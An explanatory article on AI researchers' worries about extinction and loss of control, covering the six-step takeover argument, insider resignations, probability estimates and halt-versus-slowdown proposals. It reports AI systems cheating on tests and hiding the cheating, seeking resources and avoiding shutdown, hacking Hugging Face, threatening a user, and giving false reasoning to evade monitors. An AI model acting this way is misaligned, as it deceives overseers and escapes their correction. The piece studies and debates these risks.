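# AI researchers' concern about extreme risks from powerful AI, and the case for precautionary safety research

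## Who is worried, and about what

Extreme risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Many people who build or study the most capable systems take this possibility seriously, while others in the field think it implausible. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that drew on over 100 experts and on advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, found no agreement on how likely such outcomes are. It traces the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them.

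Part of the disagreement is about when to act. Precautionary research is research into preventing a harm, done before anyone has established whether the harm is real or how likely it is. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because early measures may turn out useless or even harmful, but the damage may already be done by the time conclusive evidence arrives. Research is a milder way of acting early than a ban or a pause. A government can fund research on keeping AI under control without stopping any company from training a new model, and plenty of people could favour the research while opposing a pause.

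### How companies make a frontier system

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A single general-purpose system can draft a contract, debug a program and answer a chemistry question. Companies increasingly run these systems as agents, which pursue a goal given in plain language over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human oversight.

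Unlike ordinary software, which follows instructions written by a programmer, a frontier model gets its abilities through training. Its core is a neural network, made of many layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a "weight", that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. A training program sets the weights in two main stages, without anyone choosing them by hand.

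Pre-training comes first. For text, the network receives the start of a passage and gives a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word). If the passage is "The capital of France is", the network might give "Paris" 20%. The training program looks up the real next word, works out which way to move each weight to make "Paris" a little more probable, and moves them all by a tiny amount. It repeats this with other passages for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A network that predicts well across that much writing has had to learn grammar, facts, and a fair amount about how people reason and plan.

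The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model now produces whole answers or sequences of actions, and a human rater, another AI model, or an automatic check (such as whether a piece of code passes its tests) scores them. The training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. The score is usually called the "reward", which is a little misleading because it is a number used to determine how the weights change, not a treat for the model.

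Developers can't learn what goal an AI system is pursuing by reading its code. People write the code for the network's structure and its training procedure, including the scoring, but what the network learns is stored in its weights, where no goal is written out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed". He compares understanding such a system to neuroscience, in that researchers find some small mechanisms but still have no description of the whole system's behaviour that they can fully understand.

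Knowing the scoring rule doesn't settle the matter either. Bengio and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. "Get the coin" and "go to that place" earned exactly the same reward, so nothing in the training record could tell them apart. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. (An "aim", here, is just whatever outcome a system's behaviour steers towards across different situations. Nothing in the argument requires the system to feel anything.)

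Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI monitors that reasoning for signs of trouble. But Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this method less and less as its models improve.

### Wiener, Good and the vocabulary of the debate

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described much of this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He observed that checkers programs that learned from play could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours, sometimes with tactics that nobody had foreseen. He worried that machines act so fast that people might work out what a machine was doing only after it had finished, and that machines carry out their instructions too literally. He imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt over unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months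 earlier, and a machine that learns war from war games and wins on points at the cost of national survival. If people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (ABC News, 2026) credits Wiener with warning that intelligent machines would seek their own objectives and that humans couldn't stop them. That fits a few lines of his article, where he doubts that anything can be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. But in his bottle factory example, the problem is that the factory does exactly what its owner asked for, not that it has objectives of its own.

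This problem, making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, is now called alignment. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a set of research priorities from a conference on AI safety, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) extend the term to cover values as well as behaviour and goals, and warn that other authors define it differently. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether the system tries to do what people ask, from value alignment, which is whether it keeps to good principles when instructions are unclear or conflict, or when someone is trying to trick it. The distinction matters because a system that faithfully helps a poisoner is still goal-aligned.

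The mathematician I. J. Good supplied the other half of the modern worry in 1965, in a passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could presumably design a better one still. Good thought the resulting "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" happen and leave human intelligence far behind. But this assumes that improvements don't become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them.

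*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Warning of danger is not its main purpose, but it says the machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Researchers now use the term superintelligence for what Good called ultraintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold, roughly AI that does most such work as well as people do. Pachocki doubts that a system has to be superintelligent to be very dangerous, and thinks it only has to surpass people at enough things.

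Good's chain of machines that design machines is now called recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, with little human work. AI already does a good deal of AI research, but people still do much of the work. Anthropic's models write most of the code that the company adds to its codebase, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. At OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026), people still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. By the companies' own account, the process had partly begun by September 2026, with people still heavily involved.

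The worried researchers fear that a badly aligned system that people can't outthink could lead to loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it, which is a much stronger condition than misbehaviour. Bengio and colleagues mention an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. Nobody intended that, so the chatbot was misaligned, but its developer could still change it or switch it off. They also describe a slower, passive route, in which people hand so many decisions to AI that they lose control without any system resisting.

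### Four claims that reports often merge

A reader of the news could easily come away thinking that all the warnings concern the same event. They contain at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- AI could kill everyone.
- AI could permanently disempower people, who might survive in large numbers with no real say over their future.
- AI could cause a large disaster from which humanity recovers.
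- People could use AI to do great harm on purpose.

Extreme risk covers extinction and permanent disempowerment, but not recoverable disasters. An AI failure that brought down the power grids of several countries might not count, even if it killed a great many people.

Merging extinction and permanent disempowerment into one claim distorts the numbers. Imagine a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 2%, and the chance of permanent disempowerment without extinction at 8%. If she is asked in a survey for the chance of "extinction or permanent disempowerment", she should answer 10%. A headline that reports this as a 10% chance of AI killing everyone overstates her estimate of extinction by a factor of five. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and dismiss both risks for reasons that may only apply to extinction.

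Misuse describes a cause of harm, while the other three concerns describe outcomes, so it can overlap with any of them. A criminal using AI might cause recoverable harm or, with an engineered pathogen, irrecoverable harm. Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use from malfunctions and classify loss of control as a malfunction. This distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Keeping criminals away from a model doesn't prevent it from going wrong by itself, and aligning its goals does little on its own to stop a user who wants to cause harm. But malicious use and loss of control can occur together. Someone could deliberately direct a system to undermine human control, and Pachocki expects that a very capable agent given malicious instructions would probably go beyond what its operator intended.

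Three warnings from one week of September 2026 show the range of concerns. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year, which could mean a recoverable disaster or the start of something worse. Pachocki wrote mostly about disempowerment and how to leave the future in human hands.

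### Who counts as an "AI researcher"

All three men worked at frontier companies, which is fairly typical of 2026. Wiener and Good were mathematicians writing about machines that barely existed. Rapid progress revived their concern, which has since spread widely within the companies. Nolan counted more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, who backed a July statement about being able to slow AI development if necessary. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a leading proponent of faster development, conceded that development might have to be paced to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

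It is tempting to summarise this as "AI researchers are worried". But that phrase covers three different populations.

Staff of frontier companies have an advantage in judging the risk because they build the systems, and some see unreleased models and internal incidents that outsiders hear about late or never. But they also chose to work there, and their salaries (and often their shares) depend on the technology's success.

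Researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, are a larger and more mixed group that includes students, professors and industrial scientists. Many of them work on problems like medical imaging or the theory of optimisation, and have had no particular reason to study loss of control. AI Impacts, a research group, recruits from this population for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI).

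AI safety specialists study the risk itself at companies, universities and nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and METR, which evaluates AI models. They probably know the arguments best. But people tend to enter the field because they already find the worry plausible, so their broad agreement that the risk is serious partly reflects who joined.

The groups overlap. Anca Dragan, who signed the July statement, leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, so she is both company staff and a safety specialist. Even so, a finding about one group can't be assumed to hold for another. The 1,200 signatures show that at least that many employees were willing to sign a short statement. They don't show what share of staff agree with it, because nobody knows what the non-signers think, and they don't show what academics in fields such as computer vision think. Nor do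 they establish a common view among the signers, who disagree with one another, as The Decoder pointed out. Song and colleagues aimed to record points of broad consensus, but among people attending a conference about AI safety. Coxon's sentence about what "the people building AI" believe is at most a claim about company staff. NPR itself wrote that many AI researchers, though not all, share some version of his concerns.

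It is also unclear which way selection skews opinion among company staff. Financial interest might lead them to play the danger down, and the most frightened may resign, as Coxon did, or never apply. Yet others join a frontier company because they are frightened and want to do safety work with access to its models. The same caution would apply if conference authors as a body turned out to think extinction very unlikely. That wouldn't refute a safety team that had watched an unreleased model evade its monitors, because most of those authors would never have seen the model.

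## The argument that humans could lose control of advanced AI

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI base their argument on the systems that companies are trying to build next. Few of these researchers think that today's chatbots are about to take over. Their argument has six steps, most of which sound fairly ordinary on their own. The dispute is over whether all six will prove true, and how soon.

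Paul Christiano gave one of the fullest recent statements of this argument in three public lectures in Toronto in November (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). He co-invented the method of training chatbots on human ratings, heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He defines an "AI takeover" as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen fighting the US military.

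### 1. Companies aim at systems better than people at everything

The leading companies want AI that can do any intellectual work, including the research their own engineers now do. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports Christiano's evidence that AI is advancing quickly. On a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours, he said, AI systems completed fewer than 2% acceptably a year ago and now complete around 40%. He also said that AI made greater advances in mathematics during October 2026 than in the previous decade.

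For AI to become "better than people at everything", progress has to continue past human level and spread to work that nobody can grade quickly. A computer can often check a proof, but it's much harder to judge how well someone is running a company or a war, so AI may take much longer to master that kind of work. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes Christiano as conceding that the current pace can't last indefinitely, though he sees no evidence of a slowdown in the next four years. Capability alone also doesn't make a system dangerous, since it could surpass everyone at everything and still do what people ask.

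### 2. Training rewards results, so it can also reward cheating and concealment

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Suppose a developer trains a model to repair programs and rewards it when a repaired program passes its tests. The model can earn the same reward by rewriting the tests, so the developer adds a check for tampering. If the model cheats on 20 of every 100 attempts and the check catches 15, the other five still earn full reward, and those are the attempts in which the cheating was best hidden. This hardly matters on easy tasks, where honest attempts earn far more reward in total, but when tasks are so hard that honest attempts nearly always fail, most of the reward may go to hidden cheating.

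Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published version of Christiano's lectures, summarises him as saying that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes.

The argument also depends on graders failing to keep up with the models they grade, and on habits that a model picks up on coding tests carrying over to situations where much more is at stake. Neither is certain. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's view that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract, is more hopeful. He believes technical alignment research is going better than expected, according to Shapira in *Google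 DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*.

### 3. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and no shutdown

A system that aims to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none once someone switches it off. More computers and staying on would also help a system that aims to make money or win a game. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that very different aims lead to the same intermediate ones. On this view, nobody has to program a survival instinct, because a good enough planner would work out that staying on is useful.

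The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that research has found tendencies in existing AI systems to seek power, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is about as worried about AI as anyone, but in Persuasion's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* he describes the shutdown cases as coming from "somewhat contrived lab conditions".

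Even if power is useful for almost any aim, seizing it is not always worth attempting. A system whose only aim is to finish a translation in the next five minutes gains nothing from taking over a data centre. For a takeover to be worth trying, the system's aims have to reach well into the future, and its chance of success has to be good enough to justify the risk of getting caught. Developers could try to train systems to pursue only the immediate task, but customers want agents for long projects. In Wiblin's summary, Christiano thinks that OpenAI's agents followed nearly the whole course of a takeover attempt when they hacked Hugging Face in July, but without treating humans as obstacles or aiming to take over completely. The incident is therefore better evidence of resource-seeking than of an ambition to take over.

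### 4. Overseers lose their grip once a system outthinks them

People currently oversee AI by testing it, rating its answers and reading its written reasoning. These methods work less well when the overseer can't follow what the AI is doing. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow, so they'll have to rely on AI to review AI. He expects training on human ratings to stop working at some point for much the same reason.

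This step assumes that intelligence decides the contest, but overseers have other advantages. They own the chips and the power supply. They can run a thousand tests, and the system has to avoid suspicion in every one. Checking work is also often easier than doing it, as with a sudoku that takes an hour to solve and a minute to check. How much this helps depends on the task, since a reviewer can read every line of a sabotaged computer program and still miss the sabotage.

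Optimists quoted in the Los Angeles Times add that even the strongest AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would make dangerous attempts easy to stop. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern neural networks, disagrees. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that such a system could cause complete chaos just by talking to people, and could design biological and digital viruses. Needing human help would probably slow a takeover and make it easier to notice, but it wouldn't prevent one, because people can be hired or deceived without knowing what they're working for.

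### 5. AI that builds AI shortens the time for correction

Fixing a faulty model takes time because engineers have to notice the fault, find its cause, retrain the model and test it. If a fix takes three months and a new generation of models arrives once a year, developers can keep up. If a new generation arrives every month, the model will be three generations old by the time they finish fixing it.

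Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, says recursive self-improvement is his main reason for concern. Christiano said he had raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to around two-thirds in two months, based on data in which he had low confidence. According to Infobae, he added that three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic reviewing private data and had reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish the results, so outsiders cannot check the evidence on one of the most important points in the argument.

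Machine learning might not speed up as mathematics did. BetaKit reports that Christiano himself calls it "messier" and more limited by computing power, since a new training method needs expensive experiments, while a proof mostly needs thought. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #194*, sees a real risk of passing the point of no return in 2027 but thinks people moved their forecasts too far that month. Acceleration could also help alignment research. According to Patel, Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out how to align superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. That requires people to trust the systems' alignment research just when they are least able to check it.

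### 6. Some failures cannot be undone

BetaKit quotes Christiano as saying that incidents so far have caused "very small-scale harms", and that the same behaviour in much more powerful systems might cause irreversible harm. An AI takeover would be irreversible almost by definition, since the systems in charge would resist correction. In his lectures, Christiano calls it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or shortly afterwards. He thinks a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died.

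History partly supports the optimists. The Los Angeles Times mentions nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K bug (a date-handling fault that people feared would crash computers worldwide in 2000) as doomsday scenarios that mostly failed to come true because people adjusted. If AI fails in small ways first, and companies learn the right lessons, they may never face an unrecoverable failure. The worried researchers doubt that companies will learn the right lessons. Training away visible misbehaviour may fix the problem or may teach the system to hide it, and the two results look the same from outside until the system is powerful enough for the difference to matter.

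### Expected disaster and unacceptable odds

A simple calculation shows why people who accept the same steps end up so far apart. Suppose someone gives each step a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all six hold is then 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. At 70% per step, it is about 12%. Both people think every single step is likely, but only one of them expects disaster. (Real estimates are messier. The steps support one another, and there are other routes to losing control, such as gradually handing decisions over to AI.)

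Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky hold the strong version of the argument: they expect present methods to lead to disaster. Soares told Persuasion that if anyone builds AI better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is that literally everybody dies. International Business Times summarises the reasons given in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: nothing stops AI from advancing past human level, the goals specified in training won't remain the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself, and engineers can't inspect the plans of a network that they grew instead of designing.

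Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence depends on training going wrong nearly every time, which is the hardest part of their case to establish. Present models mostly do what people ask, which seems to be evidence against it. Their best reply is that good behaviour, like that of the agent trained to collect a coin, is consistent with more than one aim. A model could have an aim that behaving well only happens to serve for now. But this reply leaves open whether training nearly always goes wrong, so it supports doubt rather than near-certainty of disaster.

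The weaker version of the argument is only that the chance of disaster is too high to accept. Hubinger, Christiano, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have all given such warnings. Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, told Canada's House of Commons in March that it was unacceptable to deploy models that could evade human control. International Business Times quotes him comparing the current path to "Russian roulette". Hinton said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk and that people should obviously be cautious. After hearing Christiano's lectures, he called the suggestion that a takeover could come within 18 months terrifying (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque*, 2026) and said that he would pass it on to a group of government leaders.

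Arguments that refute the strong version often don't refute the weaker one. Showing that people will probably keep control is enough to answer Soares, but answering Hubinger requires showing that the chance of losing control is far below one in ten. To show that, a critic would have to find a step in the argument that is almost certainly wrong, not just one that might be.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

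Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints the posts in which he explained why. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that neither company was acting responsibly, and that their systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He said that executives express fear in private but soften their language for the press. By his account, many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were locked in a race.

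Coxon's posts report what his colleagues believe and contain no new technical evidence, so it matters that some of those colleagues confirmed his account under their own names. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He added that the risk from present models is low. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing advanced models, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both men and says that warnings this vague are impossible to validate.

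Christiano also backed Coxon, and saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

The sceptical replies were partly about Coxon himself. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman) calls him relatively junior. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that he could be so definite "after six weeks on the job" (quoted in Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). That remark doesn't fit well with Coxon's three years of research across the two companies, and it doesn't apply to Hubinger or Marks. The security experts interviewed in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security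 experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) gave a more substantial answer, that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

### The Palisade interviews

After the resignation, the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, comparing it to a coin toss. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said that a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers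 warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* also reports.

Palisade acknowledges that it approached the interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were the most likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. Only one of those 12 interviewees, Jeffrey Ladish, came from Anthropic, and he had already left. Several experienced people in the series say on camera, under their own names, that they think extinction is a serious possibility, but the interviews can't show how common that opinion is at any of the three companies.

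### The November report on unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Axios published an account of internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its central claims come from more than two dozen unnamed people who know about those debates. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) gives a full summary. According to the sources, many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some think the problems are fixable, others want the companies to stop training new models, and a middle position is to keep the strongest models for internal use.

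The sources gave two technical reasons. More capable models get better at cheating for reward, even when this means bypassing safety barriers. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning, or in some cases give false reasoning that satisfies the people monitoring them. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* quotes one unnamed researcher as saying of models smarter than people, "They will in fact be able to trick us successfully." International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* adds that the sources said the systems were difficult or even impossible to control in some tests.

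If this is accurate, cheating and weakening oversight are already practical problems for the companies. But outsiders can't inspect the models or the test records. "Many employees" could mean 10% of the staff or 60%, and the two dozen people who know about the debate don't necessarily take the same side. Pachocki's earlier on-the-record warning about relying on models' written reasoning supports one part of the account. The companies' spokespeople didn't dismiss the concerns. OpenAI's said new safety requirements might slow releases. Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company had delayed pre-training a recent model to strengthen security.

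### Personal estimates

Several of these people have put numbers on the risk. The numbers look comparable until the event and the period are written beside them.

| Who, and when | Estimate | Event | Period and conditions | Where the wording comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade; risk from present models is low | His own posts, in Hindustan Times |
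| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | Within thirty years | Paraphrase in La Nouvelle Tribune |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | BBC interview, quoted by International Business Times |
| Irving, 2026 | About half | Human extinction | None given | Paraphrase in smartmania.cz |
| Nanda, 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | None given | Paraphrase in The Jerusalem Post |
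| Christiano, September 2026 | 4% and 15% | Catastrophic loss of control | Within one year and within three | Reported by Infobae, from Gizmodo |
| Christiano, November 2026 | "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | No period; only if developers build as fast and as easily as they can | His own lecture, published by Christiano |
| Christiano, November 2026 | More like 10% than 1% | AI takeover | Over the next year | His own interview with Patel |
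| Amodei, undated | 10–25% | "Civilizational catastrophe" | None given | Reported by International Business Times |
| Turner, 2026 | 25% | "Doom", undefined | None given | Title of the interview by Shapira |
| Soares | No number; "most likely" | Everybody on the planet dies | Only if someone builds superintelligence | His own interview with Persuasion |

The figures from Hubinger, Irving and Hinton's latest estimate average 23%, but it's hard to say what that would be the probability of. Hubinger gave a minimum, so entering his figure as 10% understates his view. Irving's figure has no end date and could cover ten years or a century. The claims differ as well as the numbers, though International Business Times calls such figures "different numbers on the same claim".

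Hinton's estimate fell from 10–20% to about 10%, but the first figure covers thirty years and the second covers ten, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that he became less worried. If the risk were the same in every decade, 10% per decade would come to about 27% over thirty years (1 − 0.9³), so his concern would have grown. If he thinks that nearly all the danger lies in the next ten years, he may not have changed his mind. Christiano's September figures imply that he expects the later years to be more dangerous than the first, because a 4% chance in each of three years would come to about 11.5%, and he said 15%.

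The conditions attached to these estimates are just as easy to overlook. Christiano's coin-flip estimate assumes a race at full speed, which he doesn't expect, and he hopes the real probability is much lower. Soares's statement assumes that someone has already built superintelligence. To compare it with Hubinger's, a reader would need to know how likely Soares thinks that is by 2036. With invented numbers, a 40% chance that someone builds it by then and a 90% chance that everyone dies as a result would give a 36% chance. The estimates also cover different events, since people could survive the takeover Christiano describes. Christiano also told Patel that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow, which isn't an estimate of harm.

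Reporters have misstated even the simplest of these figures. Gold and colleagues at CNN reported Hubinger's estimate as under 10%, the reverse of what he wrote. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. The article itself gives the correct period. Irving's figure deserves more caution than Hubinger's, because a short paraphrase may have left out a condition he attached to it.

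Only Hubinger's figure and Hinton's latest cover the same event over the same period. But Hubinger gave a minimum, while Hinton accepted 10% as reasonable and said that nobody knows how to estimate the probability. On CNN, he said that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

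## What worried researchers ask for: a halt, a slower pace, or research while building continues

People's estimates of the danger from AI are a poor guide to what they want done about it. Amodei thinks a catastrophe is quite possible, yet he runs a company that builds frontier models. Irving (2026) gives even odds of extinction in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, as he did in his Palisade interview, and he recently co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence.

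Some people who take the risk seriously want to halt work towards superintelligence until somebody knows how to control it. Others want all frontier development to slow down. A third group would keep building while doing safety research, because they think the research needs the newest models and that rivals would build them anyway. These positions overlap. Amodei, for example, wants a slower industry with Anthropic still at the front of it.

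Calls to slow AI down are fairly new, even among people worried about it. According to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, those who feared extinction from AI historically dismissed actively slowing it down and hoped to design a safe superintelligence instead.

### Halting until someone can control superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They believe present methods lead to disaster, so going slower with the same methods would only postpone it. Nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone, so someone has to solve the control problem before superintelligence exists, and nobody knows how long that will take.

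The forum post *Stop AI now* makes a related case against relying on a fixed delay, arguing that people can't count on working everything out in that time because they don't yet know what they need to work out. It adds that stopping gets harder every day as the companies get richer, build more data centres and embed AI more deeply in the economy.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The next month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that gives an idea of the enforcement such a ban would need. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training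 runs, tracks AI chips, and forbids research that leads towards superintelligence.

A halt of this kind would keep existing products available. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today. Irving told 80,000 Hours that people have barely learned to use the current models, and that the benefits would keep growing even if all new training stopped for ten years. He admits there is a trade-off, since stronger models would do more things better.

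Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a great many people would die during a ten-year halt from diseases that AI could have cured. Soares would presumably accept those deaths, because he expects everyone to die without a halt, but the decision is much harder for someone who puts that risk at 1%.

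It is also hard to decide which training runs to ban. Nobody knows beforehand which run would produce superintelligence, so a ban has to cover runs well short of it, including some that would only have produced a better coding assistant. And because training methods improve, a run of a given size yields a stronger model each year. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit on run size or police the research itself, which is much easier to hide than a data centre.

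### Slowing the whole frontier

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the best-known request for a slower pace, 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Despite the request's reputation, they didn't ask anybody to slow down. They argued that the world may need to buy time but has no way to do so, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Even someone who hopes never to use these tools could sign that, which probably helps explain why the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines all did.

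By September Amodei wanted the slowdown itself. He gave two reasons: the beginnings of recursive self-improvement, which he thought had made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer, and the Hugging Face hack. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
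- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify compliance.

Under the pacing Amodei proposes, companies would keep training models but take long enough over each one to align and safeguard it, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. His proposal starts with evaluators because rivals have little reason to trust a promise to slow down if they can't check it. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

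Two months later, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He included risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and added pacing of the frontier and speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Pachocki reached a similar view at OpenAI. In *An Alien Mind* he writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He sees weaknesses in both of the main ways to train a model to behave well. Rewarding good behaviour during reinforcement learning often works, but it can fail in situations the training didn't cover. Good behaviour learned from carefully chosen text can wear off when developers then train the model hard on very difficult goals. According to Pachocki, such a model can learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify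 whatever achieves the goal.

He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety bars, meaning minimum standards a company must meet before it continues development. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these standards. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that on the day his essay appeared, OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked.

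Christiano thinks people should probably slow down now, because the security, governance and risk management needed to slow down later don't exist yet. Irving would have started slowing down already. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, he distinguished a pause of a few months, just before an especially dangerous training run, from a longer slowdown under a treaty. Even the short pause would let companies move staff from capabilities to safety and use training methods that are safer but perhaps two to ten times slower. He doesn't expect anyone to be able to stop progress completely, and worries that superintelligence would arrive fairly soon even with a slowdown.

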